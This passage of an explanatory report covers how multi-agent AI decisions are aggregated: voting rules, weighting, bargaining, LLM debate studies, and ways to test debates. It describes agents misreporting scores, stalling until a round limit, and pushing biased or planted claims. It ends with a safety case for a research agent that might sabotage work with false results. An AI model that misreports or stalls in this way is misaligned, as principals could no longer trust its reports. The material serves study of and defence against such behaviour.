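If both report honestly, the compromise Y wins. But if A alone reports Y as 4, X wins by 11 to 10, and A gets 10 instead of 7. B has no such opportunity, because A gives X ten points and B can give Z at most ten, so Z can't beat X.

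If each agent reports ten points for its favourite and none for the rest, X and Z tie. A coin flip between them then gives A an average of 5 and B an average of 5.5, which is less than either would have got from Y.

Exaggeration can also produce the compromise. If A gives ten points to both X and Y, B gives ten to both Y and Z, and each gives nothing to its least favourite, Y wins with 20 points. This is an equilibrium because the best alternative either agent could force by changing its scores is a three-way tie, which is worth less to each (about 5.7) than Y. Y would also win if both agents were honest, but because both overstated Y, a principal who took the scores literally would wrongly conclude that each agent liked Y as much as its first choice.

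Talking beforehand may help A and B settle on Y. It also lets A insist that Y is almost worthless to it, and B can't check that claim.

### How much each agent's values count

In 1955, John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding up individuals' values. As *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) sets out, he assumed that every individual and the group maximise expected utility, that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all the individuals are. It follows that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

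Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify the weights. If A and B count equally, Y wins. If A's values count double, X wins by 21 to 20, and if B's count double, Z wins by 20 to 19. The agents' choices can't show which weights are right, because an agent that rates everything from 0 to 20 makes the same choices as one that uses half those numbers. We therefore can't tell from an agent's choices whether its 10 means as much as another agent's 10.

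A common remedy is to rescale each agent's values so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 10. An agent can still manipulate the result by proposing an option that nobody wants. Suppose A proposes a fourth option, W, worth 0 to A and −90 to B. B's scale now has to stretch down to −90, which squeezes its scores for X, Y and Z to 9.1, 9.6 and 10. The totals become 19.1 for X, 16.6 for Y and 10 for Z, so A's favourite, X, wins.

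When all the agents work for one principal, that principal can set the weights. The furniture maker might decide that avoiding a late delivery is worth £3,000. The agents' own preferences then no longer matter, and they only have to estimate the savings and the number of late deliveries. If the agents serve different principals, no single principal can set the weights for everyone, so the principals have to negotiate them.

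### When beliefs and values both differ

After a debate, agents may still disagree about the facts as well as the goals. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* that the group cannot, in general, solve this by merging beliefs into one set of probabilities and values into one utility function, then choosing the action that does best. They required the group's beliefs to depend only on the individuals' beliefs, and its values only on the individuals' values. The group also had to adopt any belief that everyone shared, and could never choose an option if everyone preferred another. The only way to merge beliefs under these conditions is to adopt one individual's beliefs and ignore everyone else's.

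Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, found much the same in a related model. A weak requirement to follow unanimous preferences leads to dictatorship, and no rule meets a strong one. Exceptions are possible if one individual's beliefs or values are a weighted combination of the others'.

Gilboa and colleagues trace the problem to the rule that a group decision must follow unanimous preferences. In their example, two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so both prefer to fight. But whoever wins, their values add up to −4, so an outsider who cared about both equally would stop the duel. The two men want the same action only because their opposite values and contradictory beliefs cancel out. Mongin called this spurious unanimity.

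Gilboa and colleagues therefore require the group to follow a unanimous judgment only when everyone agrees on the probabilities involved. Under this weaker condition, the group can combine its members' values in one weighted sum and their beliefs in another.

*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) adds the requirement that the group update its beliefs correctly as evidence comes in. Values then still combine as a weighted sum, but beliefs combine as a geometric average. Suppose one agent thinks the new supplier has a 90% chance of surviving the year and another thinks the chance is 50%. The ordinary average is 70%, and the geometric average, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one, is 75%. The geometric average gives the same result whether the agents take in new evidence before or after the system merges their beliefs, but the ordinary average does not.

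Principals who disagree about the facts can also bet on them. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a robot that has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. An even split gives each 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

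A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum can't carry out this policy. Once it has seen the cake, the colour affects nobody's values, so no fixed weights would favour Alice for a red cake and Bob for a green one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another. Critch and Russell proved that such a policy has to shift the weights over time, multiplying each principal's weight by the probability that principal assigned to what the robot observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and Alice gets the cake.

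Critch had already derived this rule in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), along with a second rule that the machine must use each principal's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that principal. In 2018, Desai, Critch and Russell built a simple agent of this kind and studied its behaviour in a small simulated environment.

If the robot averages Alice's and Bob's beliefs, it treats red and green as equally likely. The bet is then worth 30 in total and the even split 40, so the robot should split the cake, even though Alice and Bob both prefer the bet. They prefer it only because their beliefs contradict each other, as the duellists' do.

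The right method depends on whom the agents serve. Two independent companies can reasonably insist on a bet that both want. If the finance and delivery agents work for the same furniture maker, the company gains nothing when one department wins a bet against the other, so averaging makes more sense. The argument for betting also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and no longer want to revise their own. The agents should therefore debate the facts first, and any bets should cover only the disagreement that remains.

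### Voting on the reasons or on the action

Even a simple majority vote can give two different answers, depending on what the agents vote about. Suppose the furniture maker should switch suppliers only if the saving is worth the delays and the new oak is good enough for its best tables. Both are partly matters of taste, and the agents judge them differently:

| Agent | Saving worth the delays? | Oak good enough? | Switch? |
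|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delivery | No | Yes | No |
| Workshop | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the agents vote on the reasons, both pass and the company switches, but if they vote on the action, it keeps the old supplier. Each agent's views are consistent, yet the group's are not, because a majority accepts each reason and a majority rejects the switch that follows from them.

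Voting on the reasons gives the principal a decision with an explanation, but it also gives the agents an incentive to lie. The delivery agent can keep the old supplier by voting against the oak as well, even though it has no objection to the oak. If the agents vote on the action instead, the delivery agent gets what it wants by voting honestly, but the principal gets a refusal that contradicts the majority's views on the reasons. The principal should announce the method before the debate, since anyone who has seen the table can pick the method that produces the result they want.

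### New options and trades

Debate can improve the options that the decision rule chooses from, but it can't replace the rule. Suppose Y is missing from the list in the score example. X then beats Z by 11 to 10, and B gets only 1 point. B has a strong reason to look for an option like Y and propose it. If A thinks of Y first, it does better to keep quiet, because it would get 3 fewer points from Y than from X. A principal who wants more compromises on the list should therefore ask the agent that is about to lose for proposals.

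Agents can also trade across issues. Suppose the size of the deposit and the strictness of the delivery terms are still open in the timber contract. Getting its way is worth 8 to the finance agent on the deposit and 3 on delivery. For the delivery agent, the values are reversed. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 5.5, but if each gives way on the issue it cares less about, each gets 8.

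They will find this trade only if they discuss both issues together and each reveals which one matters more to it. This gives an agent a reason to feign interest in an issue so that it can demand something in return for conceding it. Settling the issues one at a time removes that incentive but also rules out the trade.

### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

John Dryzek and Christian List argued in 2003 that discussion can prevent circular majorities without making people agree on what to do. It may be enough for them to agree on what the choice is about. In the three rankings of the timber options, the delivery agent ranks splitting last because it treats the choice as being about how many suppliers to manage. The other two treat it as being about how much business to give the new supplier. If the debate persuades the delivery agent to treat it this way too, it will rank keeping first,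 splitting second and switching last.

The options now lie along a line from giving the new supplier no business to giving it all of the business. Each agent has single-peaked preferences, meaning that it has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they are from that point in either direction. Splitting the business beats each of the other options by two votes to one, so the majority votes no longer form a circle, although the agents still have three different favourites.

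Single-peaked preferences also permit a strategy-proof rule, under which no agent can gain by misreporting what it wants. Suppose the delivery agent wants to give the new supplier 10% of the business, the workshop agent 40% and the finance agent 90%. The median rule picks the middle figure, 40%. If the finance agent reports 100%, the median stays at 40%. It can move the median only by reporting less than 40%, which makes the result worse for it. The delivery agent can move the median only by reporting more than 40%, which is also worse for it, and the workshop agent already has the share it wants. An average would give 46.7%, and the finance agent could raise that to 50% by reporting 100%.

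The median rule doesn't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because the theorem assumes that agents may have any preferences. With only two agents there is no middle report, but the principal can add a fixed figure before the debate and take the median of the three. The rule ignores how strong the agents' preferences are. Even if anything above 20% would seriously harm the delivery agent's goal, the result is still 40%. An agent can also try to change how the others see the question. If the delivery agent persuades them that the real issue is how many suppliers to manage, the options fall into a different order and the median may change.

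In 2013, List and three colleagues tested the idea with data from deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens discuss an issue in moderated groups. Preferences came closer to being single-peaked after discussion, especially on less prominent issues, but participants did not generally agree more on the policies themselves.

Language models may not deliver the same benefit. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reviews 1,980 discussions between groups of five agents, covering 12 topics from citizens' assemblies and 11 configurations of leading models. It tests for meta-consensus, a shared understanding of how the considerations in a dispute bear on the options. The agents rated statements about the issue and ranked the policies, both before and after talking. If they have reached meta-consensus, agents with more similar views on the considerations should rank the policies more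 similarly.

For each pair of agents, the measure takes the gap between two correlations, one for their views on the considerations and one for their policy rankings. The score is 1 minus twice the average gap. If two agents' views on the considerations correlate at 0.8 but their policy rankings correlate at only 0.3, they score 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.

The models argued as politely as people do and gave reasons as well, but their scores on this measure rose only a little, and mostly on practical questions rather than ethically contested ones. They began with about a third of the diversity of human groups. Discussion moved their views further apart, whereas it brings people's views closer together. Giving the models different personas did not reproduce the human pattern.

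Identical agents would score a perfect 1, so a high score means little unless the group started out diverse. Flechtner therefore measures diversity separately. He didn't test for single-peaked preferences, and the agents had only two rounds of discussion, much less than a citizens' assembly gets. The results still give no reason to assume that a debate between models will clarify a dispute about values the way a good human discussion can.

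### Bargaining, vetoes and the moral parliament

If every agent has to agree, each can insist on an outcome at least as good for it as the default action. Giving only one agent a veto protects that agent in the same way. A veto suits a goal that the principal doesn't want the other agents to trade away, such as safety, but it also gives those agents a reason to misreport facts to the veto holder.

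John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers should multiply their gains over the default and choose the option with the largest product. If the default is worth 0 to both A and B, the products are 10 for X, 42 for Y and 0 for Z, so they choose Y. Doubling all of A's values would double every product and leave the choice unchanged, so nobody has to decide how A's values compare with B's.

The default, meaning the outcome if the agents don't agree, does affect the result. Suppose it is worth 6.5 to A and still 0 to B. The product for X is (10 − 6.5) × 1 = 3.5 and the product for Y is (7 − 6.5) × 6 = 3. If they can't choose by lottery, they now settle on X. A gets its favourite because its default is better, so each agent has a reason to overstate how much the default is worth to it.

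Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed another approach in 2021 for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. In their moral parliament, each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates negotiate and then vote. Under proportional-chances voting, an option that receives 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. A principal could likewise give agents seats in proportion to how much each goal should count.

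As long as the agents make no deals, this way of voting is strategy-proof, because an agent that votes for anything but its favourite moves some of the probability to a worse option. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, since it covers only voting rules that don't use chance. The drawback is that a compromise never wins if it is no agent's favourite. In the score example, A votes for X and B votes for Z, so A's expected score is 5 and B's is 5.5.

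Negotiation before the vote can repair this. Y is worth 7 to A and 6 to B, so both gain if they agree to vote for it. Even a small minority has something to trade when an option's chance of being chosen is proportional to its votes, whereas under majority rule agents with 51% of the seats could ignore everyone else. But the agreement has to be binding, because A gains by breaking it. If B votes for Y as promised and A votes for X, A expects 8.5 instead of 7, and B expects 3.5 instead of 6. The principal can enforce the deal by having a program cast the agreed votes. Without such a deal, the principal may still have to take an irreversible action because a lottery chose it, which many organisations would find hard to accept.

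### Stalling

Suppose the default is worth 8 to A and 2 to B, while Y is worth 7 to A and 6 to B. Y has the higher combined value, 13 against 10. But if the agents have to reach consensus before a round limit, A does better by withholding agreement until the limit, which gives A 8 instead of 7 and B 2 instead of 6.

A can stall without openly refusing by asking for another price comparison, questioning the wording of the latest draft, or proposing options that it knows B will reject. In the transcript, this may look like diligence. Delay usually hurts human negotiators in some way, and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that when it does, the more patient side gets better terms. An AI agent loses nothing from another round unless the principal sets a penalty for delay, so it can hold out until the round limit.

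One remedy is to let the principal, or a majority of the agents, end the discussion and call a vote. Another is to change what happens after a deadlock. If failure to agree led to a coin flip between X and Z, A would expect 5 and B 5.5, so both would rather accept Y. Replacing the default with a coin flip works badly when the default is the cautious choice. If the action is hard to undo, risking it on a coin flip is worse than some stalling. The principal is then better off keeping the safe default and reviewing the debates that end in deadlock.

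### Voting rules among models with different goals

In *RoundTable* (Cho, Shu and colleagues, 2024), three agents running on GPT-4o mini had to divide 100 units of each of three goods. Each agent cared most about a different good and had instructions to maximise its own utility. In each of ten rounds, the agents exchanged messages, proposed divisions and voted. The previous round's decision always stayed on the ballot, so it served as the default. The table shows averages over 100 runs. Total utility is a percentage of the maximum, and fairness is the worst-off agent's utility as a percentage of the best-off agent's:

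| Rule | Total utility after ten rounds | Fairness | Rounds without change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 48.5 | 88.0 | 93.0% |
| Majority | 79.6 | 64.0 | 71.3% |
| Most votes | 77.0 | 58.1 | 69.1% |
| Ratings out of five | 79.9 | 67.0 | 66.7% |
| Rankings | 78.4 | 65.1 | 61.4% |
| Points to share out | 78.5 | 59.2 | 65.5% |

Cho and colleagues conclude that stricter thresholds make the outcome fairer but much worse overall. The game doesn't force this trade-off. Under the paper's utility functions, total utility is highest when each agent gets 80 units of its favourite good and 10 of each of the others, which is also perfectly equal. Giving every agent a third of each good would reach 63% of the maximum. The unanimity groups did worse than that, most likely because some of them never agreed on anything.

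The rules that let agents grade the options mainly saved time. Over the first three rounds, total utility averaged 77% of the maximum with rankings, 64% under majority rule and 22% under unanimity. After ten rounds, all the rules except unanimity produced almost the same utility.

The agents were not very good at pursuing their own goals. They proposed a division that would improve their own position in only 19% to 35% of rounds, depending on the rule. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about agents that can exploit a rule, as A does in the score example. Stronger models might misreport more, or they might find the equal division that these agents missed.

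### What happens to values in a discussion

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, took 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing the ones on which the forum's users disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then spent up to four rounds discussing in pairs who was to blame.

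When both models answered at the same time, GPT changed its first verdict in at most 3.1% of cases, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28% to 41%. Depending on the pair, the two models gave the same verdict from the start in 53% to 66% of cases, and in another 24.5% to 38.5% they agreed only after at least one had changed its verdict. When the models answered in turn, Claude and GPT agreed within one round in nearly 90% of cases if Claude spoke first, but in about 40% if GPT did. How quickly the same two models agreed on the same disputes could therefore depend on who spoke first, which has nothing to do with the merits of either side.

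When two models began in disagreement and reached consensus, the overlap between the values they cited also rose by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% when they failed to agree. The models may have found common ground, or a model that had switched its verdict may have then borrowed the other's reasons to justify it. Sachdeva and van Nuenen can't tell which, because another model extracted the values from the same messages in which the two models defended their verdicts.

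A group can also reach a more extreme position than its members held. Todorov, Müller and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, gave five different models 1,000 dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes. The models voted privately and then debated for up to five rounds. They agreed unanimously in 94.7% of cases, but their decisions moved further from the preferences millions of people had expressed in an earlier online study. The average distance from those preferences grew from 0.209 to 0.315, where 0 is a perfect match. For example, most people favour saving humans over animals, but the groups applied that preference much more rigidly.

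Todorov and colleagues attribute this change to the debate, but part of it may come from turning five votes into one decision. If five agents each save the human 80% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote saves the human 94% of the time without any discussion. Comparing the models' separate votes with the group's decisions combines both effects. Counting the majority in the first private votes would separate them. The debates also brought the groups closer to human preferences on two of the nine measures, age and gender.

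*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested models on dilemmas about whether to harm one person directly in order to help a larger number. Every model rated the harm as more acceptable in a group than alone. People shift the same way in groups because they pay more attention to the consequences, but the models gave less weight to the norm against doing harm or became more impartial between the people involved. A principal who has tested one agent and accepted how it balances rules against results can't assume that a group of copies will strike the same balance.

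### Training models to agree

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to resolve conflicts between values. Two copies received opposing personas, such as one that minimises costs and one that maximises quality, and discussed a dilemma for up to seven turns. A second model decided whether they had agreed on a concrete plan. If they had, it scored from 0 to 5 how well the result served a broad ideal of expanding everyone's ability to act. Otherwise, the reward was zero.

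During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. Another model, GPT-5.2, rated the trained model's solutions above the original model's in 57% to 63% of the cases in which it gave a consistent verdict.

The reward gives the agents no reason to defend their personas. Neither side gains when its own goal is better met, and both lose everything if they fail to agree, so giving in early is a good strategy. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise, and that they didn't measure how well the solutions satisfied both sides.

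In one published example, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One agent has to protect the client's confidentiality, and the other has to seek justice for the prisoner. The trained model recommends persuading the client to confess to the authorities, and claims that this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated". But the client may refuse, and the therapist would still have to choose between the two goals. The judging model preferred this answer to the original model's, which it criticised for overpromising, although the trained model's answer overpromises in the same way.

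### Convergence and fair compromise

Agents have converged when they end up supporting the same action. In the score example, A and B could converge on X because B gives way, or on Y because each concedes something. Both decisions are unanimous, but B gets 1 from X and 6 from Y. To tell these cases apart, the principal needs to know what each agent preferred before the discussion changed its answers.

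The principal can ask each agent to rate the options privately at the start, then compare the final decision with those ratings and with the default. If one agent gets nearly everything it wanted and the other gets less than the default would have given it, the agreement wasn't much of a compromise. The agents may misreport these ratings too, so the check works best when the principal wrote the goals and can calculate how well the decision serves each goal.

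For a longer agreement, the principal can trace where each clause came from. In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) simulated the coalition talks that followed the 2019 Flemish election. They trained a separate model on each party's manifesto, and a broker model drafted the agreement over four rounds. Another model traced the clauses back to the manifestos. A party received three points for a clause that survived intact, two if the talks had weakened it, and one if the broker had merged it with a rival's proposal. Clauses from no manifesto received no points.

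In early tests, an ordinary model acting as broker favoured moderate parties, even though it had figures for each party's bargaining power. Van Mulders and colleagues therefore used the model of the largest party, the N-VA, as the broker and instructed it to be neutral. The N-VA then had the most influence in all three simulations. This may reflect the party's real bargaining position, or the broker may have favoured the party whose manifesto it had learned.

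Counting clauses also treats them all as equally important. A party might keep ten minor promises and lose the one its voters cared about. Weighting each clause by how much its party valued it would give a better measure, provided the party stated those values before it knew what it would have to trade.

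## Testing whether a debate improves the action

Agents can agree unanimously, or reach a fair compromise, and still choose a worse action than they would have chosen without debating. To find out whether debate helps, the principal can have the agents debate past decisions whose results are known. It can then compare their final decisions with their first answers and with the decisions reached by methods that use less computation.

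### Counting the decisions that change

The numbers in this example are invented. The furniture maker replays 100 purchasing decisions, and the agents' first answers are right in 70 of them. Debate corrects 12 of the 30 wrong answers but turns 9 of the 70 right answers wrong, so 73 are right afterward.

If a wrong action costs £500 and a debate costs £10, three more right decisions in every 100 save 3 × 500 / 100 = £15 per decision, or £5 after paying for the debate. If the company instead spends £4 per decision on extra independent answers, and a vote on all of them gets 74 in every 100 decisions right, four more than the baseline, it saves £20 per decision, or £16 after paying for the answers. Voting is therefore the better choice.

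The debate changed 21 decisions, correcting 12 and making nine wrong, for a net gain of three. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) similarly reports that debate beat voting only slightly because many gains and losses cancelled out. A company that could predict the 12 corrections would hold debates only on those cases. The paper tried to use three independent answers to select cases for debate, which identified where debate would do no harm but not where it would help.

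A hundred decisions are also too few to show whether debate improves accuracy. If debate made no difference, each changed decision would be as likely to be a correction as a new mistake, and a split at least as uneven as 12 corrections to 9 new mistakes would occur by chance about two-thirds of the time. If these proportions held, the company would need about 900 decisions, with 108 corrections and 81 new mistakes, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

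The calculation assumes that every mistake costs the same. If the 12 corrected decisions would have cost £200 each and the 9 spoiled ones cost £1,000 each, debate saves £2,400 and loses £9,000. The company should therefore record how much each changed decision saved or lost.

### Choosing a fair comparison

A single quick answer from one agent is the easiest alternative for a debate to beat. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compares debate with harder alternatives, using teams of ten copies of a small model on maths problems and multiple-choice questions. In the debate, the agents read one another's reasoning, revised their answers twice and voted. In self-correction, ten agents also revised twice and voted, but each saw only its own earlier answer. In another control, the agents read reasoning about unrelated problems, to separate the effect of the arguments from that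 of a longer prompt.

| Questions and model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Maths, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Maths, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Multiple choice, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
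| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate more than doubled Qwen's accuracy in maths compared with a single answer. But self-correction, with no exchange between agents, did slightly better than debate, and so did reading about unrelated problems. Self-correction beat debate in all six comparisons, though the two differences for Llama could be due to chance.

Debate also used more tokens than self-correction. Bertalanič and Fortuna's summary gives a range of 2.1 to 3.4 times as many, although their detailed figures put the lowest ratio at 2.2. The agents read most of the extra tokens rather than writing them. For each maths problem, Qwen's debate read 15,812 tokens and wrote 2,428, while self-correction read 3,060 and wrote 2,336. If reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, debate on these problems costs 1.9 times as much as self-correction, even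 though it uses 3.4 times as many tokens. A principal should therefore compare prices and waiting times as well as token counts.

The results also depend on the settings. With a limit of 350 tokens per answer, Ministral's debate trailed self-correction by 26.3 points on the multiple-choice questions, because most of its answers ran out of space before stating a choice. A limit of 1,024 tokens reduced the gap to 3.3 points. When Qwen's answers were more random, its self-correction score on these questions fell to 60.0% and debate scored 61.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. These models were also very small by current standards, but a brief test of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in maths again favoured self-correction, by 63.0% to 58.6%.

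Another alternative is to let one agent think for longer. On the multiple-choice questions, a single Qwen agent told to check its work scored 66.7% using 619 tokens, while a debate scored 60.7% using 17,401. Bertalanič and Fortuna describe this method as at least comparable to debate for every model, but in maths Qwen's single agent scored 43.5%, 15 points below the debate.

Voting has done about as well as debate when both had the same budget. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), which covered 23 small models, debate beat a single agent by 3.3 points on school maths and 6.6 on general knowledge, but it had no advantage over a vote on nine independent answers at the same budget. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) compared debate with voting at six budgets, and the gap was never more than 0.7 points. Both methods beat one long chain of reasoning, debate by up to 9.9 points.

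These tests used questions with known answers, but companies mostly want agents that act. *PACE* (2026) summarises a study by Kim and colleagues that is closer to that use, with 260 set-ups in which agents used tools. Adding agents helped less as the single agent improved, and made results worse once the single agent scored above about 45%. That threshold may not apply to purchasing, but the finding is a reason to test the best single agent first.

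### Swapping sides and changing the order

The company may have to wait a year to learn whether a timber contract was a good choice, but it can run some tests of the debate without knowing the result. In a judged debate, the agents can argue the same case twice, switching sides the second time. If the same agent wins both times, the judge is responding to skill in debating.

The company can also reverse the speaking order, as Kovařík and Carey suggested. Suppose it debates 100 factual questions with two possible answers in both orders, and 18 verdicts change. One verdict in each of those 18 pairs must be wrong, so at least 18 of the 200 verdicts are wrong, even if nobody knows which. A model's answers also vary at random, so the company should run some debates twice in the same order to find out how much of the change is due to the order.

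In a peer debate, the tester can shuffle the order in which each agent reads the others, so that the first peer's influence can be separated from the majority's. Bertalanič and Fortuna always showed the most confident peer first. On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen's agents ended up with that peer's answer 79.1% of the time and with the majority's answer 85.5% of the time. Because that peer usually agreed with the majority, we can't tell from these figures how much each influenced the agents.

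A related test is to remove the agents' names from their answers. *When Identity Skews Debate*, by Choi, Zhu and Li, describes agents that uncritically adopt a peer's view or cling to their own earlier answer, and proposes making the answers anonymous. If the decision changes when the names are removed, the agents were responding partly to who had given each answer.

### Measuring influence, balance and responsiveness

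The transcript can also show whether one agent dominated or everyone gave in at once. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues at Virginia Tech, 2026) defines four measures for this. In each round, every agent states a position from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and another model scores that agent's reasoning from 0 to 1.

- **Engagement** is the average change in an agent's position from one round to the next, multiplied by its reasoning score.
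- **Responsiveness** measures how often agents move closer to the average position of the others, again giving more weight to well-reasoned moves.
- **Influence asymmetry** measures how unequally the agents influence one another. An agent gains influence when another moves towards its previous position.
- **Balance** is high when agreement develops gradually, and low when it arrives in a single round or the agents keep moving together and apart.

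Influence asymmetry is 1 + (Σ pₐ log pₐ) / log A, where A is the number of agents and pₐ is agent a's share of the total influence. It is 0 when all the shares are equal and 1 when one agent has all the influence. Shares of 80%, 10% and 10% give 0.42.

Balance uses the standard deviation of the agents' positions as a measure of their disagreement. Over T rounds, balance is (1 − largest fall in one round / total fall) × (1 − reversals / (T − 2)). If disagreement falls from 1.6 to 1.2, 0.8 and then 0.4, balance is 1 − 0.4/1.2 = 0.67. If it falls from 1.6 to 0.4 in one round and stays there, balance is 0. The formula gives 1 when no agent ever changes position, so a high balance is only informative if there is some engagement.

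To check the measures, Pitre and colleagues spoiled debates about politics. When one agent acted as a dictator, the score for evenly shared influence fell by 83%, while the other three scores fell by 26% to 34%. Making agents ignore each other cut the responsiveness score by 79%, and forcing them to agree early cut the balance score by 76%.

People who compared pairs of debates preferred the one with the higher combined score 70% to 75% of the time. Consensus among the agents predicted these preferences little better than chance. But people had been asked to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, which are close to what the measures capture, so some of the agreement between preferences and scores came from the instructions.

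On 100 questions with known answers, the combined score correlated with correctness at 0.52 to 0.57, while consensus correlated at 0.17 to 0.20. When the first majority was wrong, debates with high scores reached the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for those with low scores. Better discussion may not have caused these recoveries, because agents usually have to change their answers to overturn a wrong majority, and changing answers raises some of the scores. Accuracy also levelled off or fell at the highest scores, so a designer shouldn't simply maximise them.

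Equal influence isn't always desirable. Pitre and colleagues studied debates in which every agent was supposed to have an equal say. But if only the delivery agent has seen the late shipments, the others should move towards its position, and highly unequal influence may be a sign that they listened. The study used older models, including GPT-4o, and Pitre and colleagues warn that their measures can't certify a decision as correct or safe.

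### Planting a fact, a bias or a false majority

A tester who controls what each agent knows can see whether the right agent has influence. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) describes such a test, which uses hidden profiles like the one in the timber vote. The agents first answer without discussion and should usually be wrong. A single agent then receives all the facts and should be right. If the group still does worse than that agent after discussion, its members have failed to pool their facts.

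In the timber case, the tester could tell only the workshop agent that the new planks don't fit the saw. Suppose that the agent mentions this in 80 of 100 trials, another agent responds to it in 60 of those 80, and the group makes the right decision in 50 of those 60. Then the workshop agent failed to mention the fact in 20 trials, the other agents ignored it in 20, and the group gave it too little weight in 10. Asking every agent to list its evidence might fix the first problem but not the other two.

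Which agent holds the fact also matters. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) reports that people are more likely to share information that supports the option they already favour, so a demanding test gives the fact about the saw to an agent whose other information favours the switch.

The tester should repeat the trial with a false fact that the other agents could check against the records, because a group that accepts every claim would pass the first trial but fail this one.

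To test for bias, the tester can run the same debates with and without an instruction for one agent to favour the new supplier, then compare the decisions. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* predicts that a group becomes biased once its members' tendency to conform passes a threshold, which depends on their initial bias and the randomness of their answers. One biased agent might therefore have little effect while two change most decisions, so a single trial with one agent isn't enough. An agent with a hidden goal may also argue more subtly than one following a tester's instruction.

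The tester can also invent peer answers that all agree on something false and show them to an agent. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo) reports that the framing and strength of an apparent consensus turned right answers into wrong ones at rates of 44% to 98%. Because the tester wrote the peers' answers, any change in the agent's answer must come from its response to them or from random variation. The tester can measure the random variation by repeating the test without the false majority.

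### When one mistake is too many

Average results can justify using debate for small orders that the company can cancel, but they are a poor guide when a single mistake could be disastrous. Suppose ten of a company's 10,000 proposals in a year would bankrupt it, and debate cuts the chance of approving each of these from 5% to 2%. If the errors are independent, the chance of approving at least one falls from 40% to 18%. This is a large improvement, but an 18% chance of bankruptcy in a year is still unacceptable.

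Ordinary testing can't easily show that the risk of wrongful approval is low enough. If 300 dangerous test proposals produce no wrongful approvals, the true rate could still be about 1%. It takes about 30,000 tests without a failure to show, with the usual 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The tests must also resemble the real cases. An agent trying to get a harmful action approved may behave well until it encounters a proposal it can exploit.

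The company should count wrongful approvals of irreversible actions separately, since many correct decisions about small purchases can hide a wrong decision to sell a factory. It should also limit the damage a mistaken approval can do, for example by releasing payment in stages or requiring a second authorisation from someone who didn't take part in the debate.

### A safety case based on debate

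A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, sketched one in 2025 for an agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it by producing false results. It makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
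3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
4. The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome with that few errors.

The first two claims need the conditions on exploration, human judgment and obfuscated arguments described earlier. The third relies on debating every answer and action during use and regularly retraining the agent on the verdicts. The agent can still make mistakes before each retraining, so the developers assume low stakes, meaning that a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. If a wrong order costs at most £500 and retraining follows every 50 orders, the company can lose up to £25,000 before it corrects the agent. The company may be able to afford that, but it could not afford 50 mistakes that each destroyed a factory.

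In this narrow setting, the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They ask only conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, and exclude those that involve value judgments. A separate copy of the agent can advise the developers but can't run code.

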